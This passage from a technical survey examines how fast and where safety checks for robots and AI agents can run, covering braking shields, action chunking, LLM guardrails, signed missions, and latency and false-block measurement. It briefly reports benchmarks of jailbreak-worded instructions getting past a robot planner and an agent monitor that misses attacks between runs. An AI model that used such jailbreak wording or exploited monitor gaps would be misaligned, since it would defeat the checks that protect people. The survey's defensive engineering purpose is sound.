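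This flexibility requires more computation during operation. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, simulating a 30-second plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about eight seconds, four times the two-second decision period. The aircraft would remain safe, because their initial stored plan is to fly in circles that never meet, but they would never reach their destinations. Jäger and colleagues chose to calculate their safe regions in advance partly because proofs during operation may miss deadlines on a robot's small on-board computer.

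### Keeping a braking path ready

For a robot arm working next to a person, the obvious fallback is to brake. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a safety shield on this idea, and Thumm and colleagues later extended it into a system called SARA shield. In every control cycle, it goes through these steps:

1. It takes the next short step of the movement that the robot intends to make.
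2. It adds a complete braking path, from the end of that step to a standstill. The arm brakes along its intended path, so it slows down without swerving.
3. It calculates everywhere the person could reach before the robot has stopped. Any part of the body may move at up to 1.6 metres per second in any direction, and the calculation also allows for errors and delays in measuring the person's position.
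4. It calculates the space that each part of the robot will pass through and tests whether the two regions overlap. It represents arms, legs and robot links as cylinders with rounded ends, which a computer can compare quickly.
5. If no harmful contact is possible, the robot executes the step, and the shield keeps the new braking path in reserve. Otherwise, the robot follows the last braking path that passed the check.

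The robot can keep moving during a check because it already has a safe braking path to follow if the check is late. Suppose it is executing step 7, and the shield has already verified a braking path that begins where step 7 ends. During step 7, the shield checks step 8 together with a new braking path that begins where step 8 ends. If the shield approves both before step 7 ends, the robot executes step 8 with the new braking path in reserve. If the shield rejects them or hasn't finished, the robot brakes along the old path.

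In both cases, the robot's next movement has passed a check and ends in a verified stop. The same reasoning applies to every later step. The robot starts at a standstill, which is safe, so by induction it never has to make an unchecked movement, as long as the software treats a missing verdict as a refusal.

The old braking path remains safe even though the person has moved since the shield checked it, because the check allowed for every position the person could reach before the robot stopped.

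Thumm and colleagues measured a computing time of 0.41 ± 0.29 ms on a laptop processor. A separate real-time computer ran their physical arm at 166.7 cycles a second, or 6 ms per cycle. A check that always took 10 ms would never finish within a cycle, so the arm would stay safely in its starting position.

A designer could make room for a ten-millisecond check by making each step 12 ms long. Two steps pass between the measurement and the start of the new braking path, so this interval would grow from 12 to 24 ms, and the shield would have to predict the person's movements 12 ms further ahead. At 1.6 metres per second, the person could move another 19 mm in those 12 ms.

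Occasional delays would disrupt the robot's motion much less than they do in an ordinary control loop. If the check had the same delays as AEGIS, the tool-call firewall, and each step lasted 23.1 ms, AEGIS's 99th-percentile delay, about one verdict in a hundred would be late, or one every 2.3 seconds. An arm braking at 2 m/s² would slow by about 0.05 m/s during one step, then speed up again if the next verdict arrived on time. In the Franka arm example, a delay of the same length stopped the arm completely.

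### How much a robot can still do behind the shield

A verified fallback guarantees that the robot can stop, but a robot that stops too often is of little use. To measure how different safety methods affect efficiency, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving in screws, for three minutes each. They then simulated an arm moving back and forth in the same workspace under each method. Efficiency is how much of its path the arm completed relative to an arm that ignored the person. The figures below are for an arm with a blunt tool.

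| Safety method | Efficiency | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever a person is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | 0.09 ms |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 0.12 ms |
| Stop at the last possible moment before any contact | 59.2% | 0.15 ms |
| SARA shield, assuming that any contact could trap the person | 82.3% | 0.36 ms |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 0.41 ms |

The method that stops at the last possible moment also always has a verified braking path available. SARA shield is more efficient because it allows contact when the robot's kinetic energy is too low to cause injury. The permitted energy depends on whether the person can move away. For an arm with a sharp-edged tool, the limit for contact with a hand is 0.375 joules if the hand is free to move and 0.02 joules if the robot could trap it.

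The shield decides which limit applies by checking whether the person could be between the robot and a surface such as a table, whether the gap could be narrow enough to trap that part of the body, and whether the robot could be moving towards the surface. This extra analysis helps make SARA shield the slowest of the methods compared. It takes about a quarter of a millisecond longer than stopping at the last possible moment, but raises efficiency by a third of the full path.

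Results on a physical arm were similar: 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for stopping at the last possible moment. The arm also hit a force-measuring device in tests with four tool shapes and the limits for five parts of the body, and no measured force exceeded its limit. But the guarantee assumes that nobody deliberately moves into a harmful contact, and that the system can measure the person's position within a known error and delay.

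Measuring the person's position can take far longer than the check. The physical tests relied on a motion-tracking system. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with cameras and learned models that estimate a person's pose and predict their next movements. This took a median of 65.86 ms on a powerful desktop computer. About 45 ms of that was for testing whether the images and movements resembled the models' training data, because the predictions are unreliable when the inputs don't.

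A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 13 cm in 65.86 ms, but less than a millimetre during the 0.41 ms check. On such a robot, a faster camera system would save more space than a faster check. The models compensate for some of their delay by predicting where the person is likely to go. As a result, the region they mark as occupied has a median volume 7.6 times smaller than if they assumed the person could move at 2 metres per second in any direction. The paper leaves timing guarantees to future work.

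### Checking movements before the robot needs them

A motion model usually produces a whole chunk of actions at a time, so software can check the chunk before the robot starts it. If the robot stands still while the model computes the next chunk, the check lengthens each pause. With asynchronous execution, the robot carries out one chunk while the model prepares the next, and the check can run during that time too.

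*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) introduces real-time chunking, a method in which the robot keeps carrying out one chunk of movement while the model produces the next. Each chunk contains 50 steps of 20 ms, or one second of movement. The model needs 97 ms to produce a chunk with this method and 76 ms without it, and sending data over the local network adds 10–20 ms. The robot therefore carries out about six more steps of the old chunk before the new one arrives.

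Switching to the new chunk at that point can cause a sudden jerk. Suppose the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. Jumping from one path to the other is unsafe even though both paths are safe. Averaging them may be worse, because the path halfway between them can go straight through the obstacle.

Real-time chunking tells the model which steps the robot will have completed before the new chunk is ready. The model treats those steps as fixed and generates a continuation, much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture. The old chunk's remaining steps also influence the new one, but later steps have less influence. The robot can therefore respond to new camera images without abruptly changing its plan.

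Black and colleagues compared four methods on six tasks with a two-armed robot, including folding a shirt, plugging in a network cable, and striking a match to light a candle. The 480 attempts took 28 hours. In some, they added a delay of 100 or 200 ms to every model call. Real-time chunking worked as quickly with the delay as without it. Pausing between chunks made the robot steadily slower as the delay grew, and the two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made it shake so violently that they triggered its protective stop.

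A 10-millisecond check on each chunk of actions takes half of a 20-millisecond step. The robot changes chunks only between steps, so the check would delay the new chunk by one step at most. In the experiment, real-time chunking lost no speed even at the largest delay, 200 milliseconds.

There may be time for much slower checks, too. Suppose the robot requests a new chunk every 25 steps. When the new one arrives six steps later, the robot has used 31 steps of the old chunk and has 19 left, so a check could take up to 380 ms before the robot ran out of movements. If the model took 200 ms longer, only nine steps, or 180 ms, would remain. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, the 2026 system described earlier, similarly leaves time by requesting each chunk 200 ms before the arm needs it.

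The robot can also follow the remaining steps if the check rejects the new chunk. But they last only a fraction of a second, so the robot still needs a verified way to stop when they run out.

The check has to examine the movement the robot will actually make. If other software smooths the chunk or blends it with the previous one after the check, the verdict no longer applies. In the obstacle example, a checker could approve both paths, over and under the obstacle, and the robot would still hit the obstacle if it followed their average. The check should therefore come after any blending and include the point where the two chunks meet.

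### When an approved movement goes out of date

The drawback of checking in advance is that the result is based on the scene as the cameras last recorded it. Even the first step of a new chunk relies on an image about 120 ms old. If the robot changes chunks every 25 steps, the image is 620 ms old by the time the next chunk starts. The table shows how far a person walking at 1.6 metres per second could have moved by then.

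| Movement | Age of the observation | Distance the person could have walked |
|---|---|---|
| End of a step that SARA shield checked in a 6 ms cycle | 12 ms | 0.02 m |
| Start of a new chunk | 120 ms | 0.19 m |
| End of the chunk's use | 620 ms | 0.99 m |
| End of the chunk's use, with 200 ms of extra model delay | 820 ms | 1.31 m |

These figures follow from the system's timing. The first row leaves out any delay in measuring the person's position. A ten-millisecond check adds only 16 mm to each distance. Most of the problem comes from using one observation for more than half a second of movement.

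A checker could allow for this by treating everywhere the person might walk during the chunk as occupied. But it would then have to reject any chunk that brought the arm within about a metre of someone, even someone standing still. SARA shield also treats everywhere the person might move as occupied, but only until the end of the next step and the braking path that follows it. If the person hasn't moved by the next cycle, it can approve another step.

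The two methods therefore work well together, with a slower check examining each chunk once and a fast one monitoring the robot while it moves. Thumm and Althoff designed their shield for this arrangement. The learned controller might choose a new target five times a second while the shield runs 250 times a second, or 50 times for each of the controller's decisions. A filter based on a control barrier function could do the fast check instead.

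Some parts of the slower check's verdict stay valid for the whole chunk. If every step keeps the joints within their limits and the gripper inside a fixed workspace, that will still be true a second later. A verdict that depends on people or loose objects can expire because they may move, and the robot can't lock them in place the way a database locks a record.

The designer can give a check's verdict an expiry time. Suppose a robot picks parts from a conveyor belt moving at 0.1 metres per second, its model treats the parts as stationary, and the gripper can tolerate an error of 20 mm. The part moves that far in 200 ms. If a chunk of actions becomes available 120 ms after the observation it is based on, the robot can safely use only the next 80 ms, or four steps of 20 ms each. It then needs a newer observation, or a model that predicts where the part will be.

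The fast check may miss this kind of error. SARA shield checks for contact with people, so it would not stop the arm from closing its gripper on empty air.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

Everything so far works only if the robot has a safe fallback movement. An arm bolted to a table can usually brake and stay where it is. For some machines, stopping requires continuous control, and for others it is impossible or puts someone else in danger.

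A humanoid needs a steady stream of commands just to stand. The simplest model of a fall treats the robot as a rigid body that pivots freely at its feet:

**lean after t seconds = initial lean × cosh(t × √(g ÷ height))**

In this formula, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), height is measured from the ground to the robot's centre of mass, and cosh is a function that rises slowly at first and then almost exponentially. If the centre of mass is one metre above the ground and the robot starts with a 1° lean, the lean grows to 1.0005° after ten milliseconds, 2.5° after half a second and 11.5° after one second. A single ten-millisecond gap in commands is therefore almost harmless, but withholding all commands until a slow check finishes could make the robot fall.

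In Mehmood and colleagues' design, a verified fallback must end with a command the machine can repeat forever. That works for an arm at rest, but no fixed command keeps a humanoid upright after a push. A humanoid's fallback has to end with a balance controller that keeps responding to the robot's movements, and the check must not be able to block that controller.

A balanced stop also takes time, up to a second on the Unitree G1 described earlier. A person can walk 1.6 metres in that second, so a shield that allowed for every possible movement would have to keep this humanoid further from people than it would keep an arm that stops in half a second.

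A drone can hover while it waits for a check to finish. If its motors stopped, it would fall 1.2 metres in half a second. Hovering requires power and a working controller, so the drone also needs somewhere to land. Mehmood and colleagues suggest the nearest emergency landing site as the fallback. An aeroplane can't hover, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that it can fly in a safe holding circle. A spacecraft can wait in an orbit that avoids other spacecraft.

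Stopping a car in a traffic lane may cause a collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and the one in front brakes as hard as it can. If the driver behind takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide unless they started at least 30 metres apart. Mehmood and colleagues therefore propose a fallback in which the car steers to the side of the road before stopping. For this to be safe, the checker has to keep confirming, as the car moves, that the lane beside it and the roadside are clear.

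Such a fallback also takes longer than braking an arm, which makes it harder to check. According to Hobbs and colleagues, predictions become more sensitive to errors the further ahead they extend. If the prediction has to cover ten seconds of traffic, the region that other vehicles might occupy could grow so large that the checker rejects almost every manoeuvre.

The fallback can also cause harm. The US Air Force's F-16s have a system that takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls it upright and pulls up. In May 2016, it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn, after the aircraft had dropped more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. Yet the system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. For example, the system must not pull up while the aircraft is landing, refuelling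 in flight or flying too slowly for the manoeuvre.

Robots need similar exceptions. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two physically connected robots, where a sudden movement by one could damage both. Stopping an arm instantly can also be unsafe if it is holding a patient or pouring hot liquid. If the arm stops mid-pour, the cup overflows, so its fallback has to tilt the jug back before the arm stops.

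## Where should checks that depend on the meaning of a task be placed?

Suppose someone tells a household robot to carry a pan of hot oil from the hob to the sink, past a child playing on the floor. A safety filter can keep the pan a set distance from the child and slow the robot as the two get closer. But the filter treats the pan and the child only as shapes, so it would allow the same path whether the pan held hot oil or cold water.

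Distance measurements alone cannot determine whether a robot should move a pan of hot oil while a small child is in the kitchen. The child may reach for the handle and be burned. The parents may have forbidden the robot to move hot pans while the child is there, or they may want the pan cleared away because the child is there. A task-level check tests what the robot is about to do and why, so it needs information about what the objects are, what the robot has permission to do and what the user wants.

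Some of this knowledge becomes geometry once software has translated it into numbers. If the robot carries the pan 0.9 metres above the floor at 0.5 metres per second, spilled oil travels about 0.2 metres forward before it lands, so the filter needs a larger clearance. Braking also pushes the oil up the front of the pan:

**rise at the rim = half the pan's width × braking ÷ 9.81 m/s²**

Braking at 2 m/s² raises the oil in a 28 cm pan by about 29 mm, and sloshing can raise it further. Braking at 0.5 m/s² raises it by only 7 mm, but the robot then needs 25 cm to stop instead of 6 cm.

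A task-level check can determine once that the pan holds hot oil, then give the filter a larger clearance, a lower speed limit and a gentler braking rate. The filter applies these limits to every command, so the slower check doesn't have to run inside the control loop.

### What it costs to check meaning

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails, which are runtime safety checks around language models. A simulated household robot carried out tasks planned by GPT-4o, an older language model. Each guardrail examined the instruction, the plan or the individual actions.

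The researchers timed the guardrails alone on safe tasks. Without a guardrail, harmful instructions worded to get past the planner led to the harmful result 47.7% of the time.

| Guardrail | How it decides | Mean time per safe task | Harmful instructions that still led to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Compares text and object states with fixed rules | 0.00 s | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard | Call a single fine-tuned model | 0.12–0.60 s | 19.6–34.1% |
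| RoboGuard | Uses a language model to turn rules into logic for the scene | 7.59 s | 23.9% |
| MADRA | Has several language-model agents debate the instruction | 9.72 s | 13.4% |
| RoboSafe | Uses a language model to reason about every action | 22.81 s | 5.8% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it blocked 91% of the safe tasks. The robot completed only 11.3% of the safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail. A check this strict might stop the robot from moving the oil out of the child's reach. The best version of Llama Guard blocked 1.7% of safe tasks, and AgentSpec, the rule language described earlier, blocked 3.4%.

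Most checks that depend on the meaning of a task take too long for a robot that is already moving. A child walking at 1.6 metres per second covers almost a metre in 0.60 seconds and 12 metres in 7.59 seconds. But the robot can usually wait several seconds before it picks up a pan from the hob, so a slow check should run then.

An early check also stops a dangerous task sooner. When Llama Guard checked only the text of the instruction, it ended the tasks it blocked after 2–6% of the time the unguarded robot took. When it ran after the plan was finished, this rose to 30–88%. AgentSpec checks each action just before the robot executes it. Its computing time is negligible, but it ended tasks after 51–115% of the unguarded robot's time, because the robot had already planned the task and carried out some of the steps.

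The instruction alone may not reveal the danger, though, because "carry the pan to the sink" doesn't mention a child. Adding the robot's camera image made both fine-tuned models less accurate. The share of harmful instructions that Llama Guard missed rose from 40% to 54% when it checked instructions, and from 44% to 66% when it checked plans. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models judged the whole request safe because harmless household objects filled most of the image. A designer could instead have the robot's vision software identify the objects first, then run the check on the resulting list.

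### Interpreting the rules and testing the plan

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, designed RoboGuard to work from such a list. The robot keeps a map of the regions around it and the objects in each one. The designer supplies general rules, such as not harming people, and RoboGuard applies them in two stages:

1. A language model reads the rules and the map, then writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "never" and "not until". It doesn't see the user's instruction, so a misleading instruction can't influence it directly.
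2. Ordinary software turns the constraints into an automaton, a network of states linked by the robot's possible actions. It follows the plan through this network one action at a time and approves the plan only if it ends in an accepted state.

For the hot oil, the first stage might produce this constraint:

**after pick(pan), never goto(play area) until place(pan)**

A plan to pick up the pan, cross the play area and put the pan in the sink would fail, but the robot could still enter the play area after putting the pan down. The second stage can enforce this restriction without any knowledge of oil or children.

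The first stage is slow because the language model processes about 4,300 tokens (word fragments) each time. The second stage is far faster, averaging 0.54 ms over 28 short plans in *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026). This average excludes the time spent running the language model and building the automaton, and each plan was timed only once.

Asking the model to skip its written reasoning would shorten the first stage but make it less reliable. When Ravichandran and colleagues tried this, attempts to obtain a harmful plan succeeded 12.8% of the time, up from 4.3%.

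A better way to save time is to reinterpret the rules only when the rules or the map change, and to run the fast test on every new plan. In one experiment, a wheeled robot started with no people on its map, so RoboGuard imposed no constraints. When the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a constraint that prevented the robot from driving into them.

A child walking into the kitchen would trigger the same kind of update, but the update could take several seconds, and the old constraints would apply until it finished. The designer can avoid this delay by having the model write constraints in advance for a child who might appear. Otherwise, the robot needs a simpler rule that stops it while the model updates the constraints.

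The fast test can also miss a danger that the plan doesn't mention. Das and colleagues point out that a command such as "go to the sink" doesn't name the regions on the way, so RoboGuard could approve it even if the route crosses the play area. Their system, GARV, looks up the route and adds each region to the plan before testing. In 12 cases designed to hide a forbidden region, the test approved every original plan and rejected every expanded one. The expanded plans took 0.69 ms to test, not counting the time to work out the route.

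GARV can also search for a safe detour. On simulated maps with 100 regions, the search took a median of about 2 ms when it allowed the longest detours. But the robot may still cross the play area if the navigation software plans its own route to the sink instead of following the detour.

The planner and the checker must also use the same command format. When Das and colleagues combined RoboGuard with a language-model planner, 5 of 14 cases produced no verdict because the two programs represented "inspect" commands differently. The robot should treat a missing verdict as a refusal. A wrong map is harder to detect because a correct test can still approve a dangerous plan if the map lists the oil as cold or leaves out the child.

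### Checking permission once per mission

A robot doesn't have to repeat every part of a permission check before every action. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system in which the user approves a structured mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, any limits or conditions, and an expiry time. The user then signs the mission digitally so that the robot can detect any later change.

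In the hot oil example, the mission might allow one particular robot to carry one particular pan from the hob to the sink within ten minutes, at no more than 0.5 metres per second, as long as no child is in the kitchen.

The robot can verify the signature once, before it moves, and keep the verified mission in protected memory. Before each action, it only needs to check that the mission is still valid, that current conditions meet the mission's requirements, that the action is within its scope, and that each value came from a permitted source. For example, the camera may supply the child's position, but a note on the fridge can't change the pan's destination.

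For a mission with n actions, the average time per action is:

**average time = (signature check + hash) ÷ n + short tests + log entry**

The hash is a digital fingerprint of the mission. Chepuri and Srivastava give no timings for this formula, but an example shows how much time caching could save. If the signature check and hash take 5 ms, and the short tests and log entry take another 0.2 ms, repeating everything for 50 actions would take 260 ms. Doing the 5 ms signature check and hash only once, before the robot starts moving, would reduce the total to 15 ms, or an average of 0.3 ms per action.

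A robot can store its list of permitted objects for the whole mission, but it has to keep checking whether a child is in the kitchen.

The system also enforces only the conditions that someone has written down. In an early test, Chepuri and Srivastava left out a low-battery condition they had meant to place on returning to base, so AuthGuard-R approved the action without it. Similarly, a mission that doesn't mention children could authorise the robot to carry oil past a child. Their design therefore also requires a separate safety check to approve each action.

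A refusal can itself be dangerous once the robot has lifted the pan. Chepuri and Srivastava propose authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position or asking for help. For this robot, the list should include putting the pan down in a safe place and must not include simply opening the gripper.

### Ethical rules that take 76 milliseconds

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLEEC@run.time, which applies social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules while a robot works. Each rule has a default response and a list of exceptions. If several exceptions apply, the last one on the list takes priority.

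One example is a care robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercises. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

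A similar rule could have the kitchen robot carry the pan when asked, unless a child is nearby. In that case, the robot should ask an adult to take the child out of the room, or leave the pan where it is if no adult is available.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested nine rules in 750 simulated situations. A TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, sent the conditions over Wi-Fi to a workstation, which returned the correct response every time. The overhead averaged 76.1 ms, with a 99th percentile of 93 ms and a maximum of 104 ms.

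The program that evaluates the rules accounted for only 1.68 ms of the average time. Most of the rest was spent processing the conditions and passing data between programs. But with much larger rule sets, evaluation time roughly quadrupled each time the number of clauses doubled.

A patient is unlikely to notice a delay of a tenth of a second before an exercise prompt, a meal reminder or a call to a nurse. The kitchen robot can also wait that long before it lifts the pan. But a child running at 4 metres per second covers 42 cm in 104 ms, so a robot already carrying hot oil needs a faster way to react. De Sanctis and colleagues similarly want the robot's ordinary control logic, rather than these rules, to handle severe physical problems.

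### Can a rule check be almost free?

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) reports that rule checks can take less than a microsecond. In the study, a layer of rules sits between an agent and a simulated robot arm on a mobile base. Before each action, the layer tests whether the robot may use that skill in its current setting, then compares details such as force, speed and location with the limits.

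Over 5,000 calls, these rule checks took 0.47 microseconds on average and 0.72 microseconds at the 99th percentile. A 1,000 Hz joint control loop could run them in every cycle, using less than 0.1% of each control period.

However, the measurement covers only comparisons between values already in a Python program's memory. It excludes the time needed to detect a child with a camera or send messages between programs. Qin and colleagues estimate that messaging would add 100 to 500 microseconds to each call to the rule layer on a real robot running ROS 2. That delay is negligible if the robot checks once per action, but the upper figure exceeds the roughly 300 microseconds that the Franka arm leaves for the user's entire control computation.

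Qin and colleagues themselves recommend control barrier functions or hardware interlocks instead for loops with less than a millisecond to spare. Sensing takes even longer, about 66 ms for the camera system described in the previous section.

A check before an action also can't detect problems that arise once the action has started. In the simulation, some approved actions later broke a rule, for example because the arm pressed too hard or a person came too close. Systems that checked only beforehand continued the action in 100% of these cases. Qin and colleagues added a monitor that compared the robot's state with the rules throughout the action, which reduced this to 22.2%. Each comparison took about 0.26 microseconds.

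The size of this improvement depends on the simulation's settings, because the researchers chose how likely the monitor was to detect a violation in each environment. No unsafe action continued at the highest setting, while 79.6% did at the lowest. The monitor detected only 24.8% of people who came too close, because it checked proximity only in environments designated as shared with people. A kitchen robot would need to check proximity all the time.

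One of the systems that continued 100% of the time was an imitation of RoboGuard that checked each action only before it started. That figure doesn't apply to the real RoboGuard, which rechecks plans as its map changes. But any robot that relies on a single check has the same weakness as the imitation.

### Reacting to a rule without calling a model

A robot can react quickly to a rule in ordinary language if a model has translated it into code beforehand. *TypeGo* (Chen, Schott and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should step back half a metre when anything comes within 20 cm. A language model converts the rule into two short Python functions, one to test the condition and one to carry out the response. The robot then runs the test continually without calling the model again.

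TypeGo runs these tests in its fastest layer, while slower layers choose actions, divide tasks into parts and decide which task may use the robot's body. On a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, handling a triggered rule took about 50 ms. The response can interrupt the skill the robot is running only if the developer has made that skill interruptible.

For the hot oil, the rule could make the robot brake gently and hold the pan level when a child approaches. The trigger distance would matter more than the delay. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second and braking gently at 0.5 m/s² needs one second to stop. In that time, a running child covers 4 metres and the robot covers another 0.25. The 50 ms delay adds about 0.23 metres, so the rule would have to trigger when the child was about 4.5 metres away, not counting the camera's delay.

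Many kitchens are smaller than that, and in them no fast check can make it safe to carry the oil past a child who might start running. The task-level check should therefore keep the pan on the hob until the child has left, and the faster checks should deal with a child who comes back unexpectedly.

The layers can also run on different computers. A remote server can do the slow interpretation, as long as the robot waits for the result before picking up the pan. Any check that may have to stop the robot should run on board, because a lost connection could disable a remote check. The fastest checks need a real-time computer that camera processing can't delay.

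The table applies this division to the hot oil. The times are for the systems described above, and the time for checking an individual action is Qin and colleagues' estimate of the message delay.

| Check | Layer | How often | Time | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this instruction acceptable? | Before planning | Once per instruction | 0.12–0.60 s | Remote server or robot's main computer |
| What do the rules mean in this kitchen? | Planning | At the start and when the map changes | Several seconds | Remote server |
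| Is the signed mission genuine? | Planning | Once per mission | No published timing | Robot's main computer |
| Does the plan, including its route, avoid the play area? | Planning | Every new plan | Under 1 ms, once the route is known | Robot's main computer |
| Should the robot first ask an adult to take the child out? | Between planner and skills | When relevant conditions change | 63–104 ms | Local workstation or robot's main computer |
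| Does the mission still permit this action? | Between planner and skills | Every action | 0.1–0.5 ms | Robot's main computer |
| Has a child come too close? | Monitoring during the action | Continually | About 50 ms, plus sensing | Robot's main computer |
| Does the movement respect the clearance, speed and braking limits for hot oil? | Motion control | Every action chunk, then every command | Must fit the control period | Real-time computer on the robot |
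| Is every joint within its limits? | Joint control | Every cycle, often 1,000 times a second | Microseconds | Real-time computer on the robot |

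## What besides average speed decides whether a check can be deployed?

A published time for a safety check depends on when the timer starts and stops. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a system that tests the activity records of several agents against 25 rules. It detects a violation in a median of 8.4 ms but needs 127 ms to act on it, so the median detection time alone understates the delay by a factor of 15. At the 99th percentile, detection takes 23.1 ms and enforcement takes 192 ms.

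The gap can be even larger when a check runs at intervals. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tests a monitor for AI agents on supercomputers. Its analysis takes less than 0.1 ms, but it runs only once a second. The median detection time was about 500 ms for each of four attacks because the researchers launched every attack halfway between two runs. An attack that began just after a run could go unnoticed for almost a second. By the time of detection, the agent had sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack, which is enough to contain a password.

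For a blocking check on a tool call, the timer should start when the agent's software hands over the proposed action and stop when the tool receives the approved one. That interval includes network time, logging and any data conversion. For a protective stop, the measurement should cover the overall response time used earlier to calculate separation distances.

### Testing under realistic conditions

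The first call to a safety check after a restart is often slow because the software still has to load its rules and open its connections. A robot can complete this setup before it moves. A company whose servers start and stop with demand will have these cold starts all day, so it should report their latency separately from that of later calls.

A check's latency also depends on what else is running at the same time. Yuan and colleagues timed *AEGIS*, the tool-call firewall, with 1,000 calls one after another, so their test doesn't measure how long calls would queue if many agents used the service at once. A realistic test on a robot would run the cameras, the motion model and the logging together until the computer has warmed up.

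| What to settle | Enterprise software | Robot control loop |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | From the tool call until the tool receives it | From the sensor reading until the motor controller receives the command |
| Cold starts | Report separately | Complete before the robot may move |
| Load | The busiest expected hour | All other software running, computer at working temperature |
| Hardware | Production servers and network | The robot's own computer and network |
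| Result | Median, 99th and 99.9th percentiles, share of timeouts | Worst-case bound, or missed deadlines and the longest run of them |

Small samples can't give reliable estimates of high percentiles. Even 1,000 calls include only one above the 99.9th percentile. *AgentWall* lists 0.745 ms as both its 95th percentile and its maximum because it has too few test cases to separate the two. That slowest case was the first in the list, so it may reflect start-up work. The summary leaves out a test of 35 rapid calls, which took 10.1 ms.

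A joint control loop that runs 1,000 times a second completes 3.6 million cycles an hour. Yet a one-hour test with no missed deadlines shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about three misses an hour under the test conditions. The pattern of misses also matters, because the Franka arm described earlier would keep moving through 25 isolated misses in an hour but would stop after 25 in a row.

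If a check has a fixed number of steps and runs on a processor with predictable timing, engineers can calculate an upper bound on its running time instead of relying on tests, as Wabersich and colleagues did for their electric motor. A language model's running time depends on how much text it generates, so in practice a timer has to set the limit.

### Why workstation results don't carry over to robots

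The computer inside a robot is usually slower than a workstation, has less high-speed memory and may slow down as it heats up. These limits delay some calls more than others. A check might take twice as long on average but ten times as long when the camera software is using the same memory. Scaling a laptop average by the ratio of processor speeds would miss those slow calls.

Benchmarks of motion models have a similar limitation. In *Acting While Understanding*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a model into a slow part that interprets the scene and a fast part that produces movements. This raised the model's rate from 3.4 to 35.6 outputs a second, while the robot's control loop ran at 20 cycles a second. But they measured the model's rate on a server with an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

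The server produces 35.6 outputs a second, or one about every 28 ms if it handles them one at a time. That leaves 22 ms of the 50 ms control period for everything else, including communication between the server and the robot, which the measurement doesn't cover. A 10 ms check would use almost half of the remaining time. On a processor half as fast, the model alone would take 56 ms and miss every deadline.

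### What false blocks cost

A false block occurs when a check stops an action that it should have allowed:

**false-block rate = safe actions blocked ÷ all safe actions**

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) pairs the false intervention rate with the share of rule-breaking actions that the check stops. A designer needs both figures, since a check that blocked everything would catch every violation but also block every permitted action.

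*Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that AEGIS blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls (six calls). Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%. At 1.2%, an agent that makes 100 harmless calls would have about one blocked on average, with a 70% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent.

Each one may need a person. *Aegis OS* (2026), which describes an unrelated system for coding agents, assumes that someone needs five seconds to look at a request and confirm it. The average delay per harmless call is then:

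**average delay = check time + false-block rate × time to resolve a block**

With AEGIS's median check time of 8.3 ms, the average delay per check is 8.3 + 0.012 × 5,000, or about 68 ms. False blocks account for 60 ms of this, because they occur in 1.2% of checks and each takes 5,000 ms to clear. Cutting their rate to about 1.0% would save as much time as making the check instantaneous. A block lasts far longer if nobody is at the screen to clear it.

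The more often a check runs, the lower its false-block rate has to be. The table uses the same 1.2% rate for different layers, although a real check on a robot's movements would have its own rate.

| What the check examines | Checks | Average time between false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | One every 3 s | 4 min 10 s |
| Action chunks | 2 a second | 42 s |
| Motion commands | 50 a second | 1.7 s |
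| Joint commands | 1,000 a second | 0.08 s |

A check that runs 50 times a second would need a false-positive rate of about 0.00007% to cause only one false block in an eight-hour shift. This is another reason to run a fallible check once per action chunk and use simple numerical limits to check individual commands.

### Why errors come in clusters

False blocks on a robot are rarely independent of each other, so an average of 1.7 seconds between them usually doesn't mean constant separate interruptions. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 10 mm between checks 20 ms apart, so the check receives nearly the same input both times. A reflection that causes one false block will probably cause another in the next cycle.

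Suppose false blocks come in bursts of one second, or 50 checks. At the same 1.2% rate, a burst would begin about every 83 seconds. The robot would have far fewer interruptions, but each would be more disruptive. An arm with a verified braking path barely slows down for a single refusal, whereas a one-second burst brings it to a complete stop if it is moving at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 m/s².

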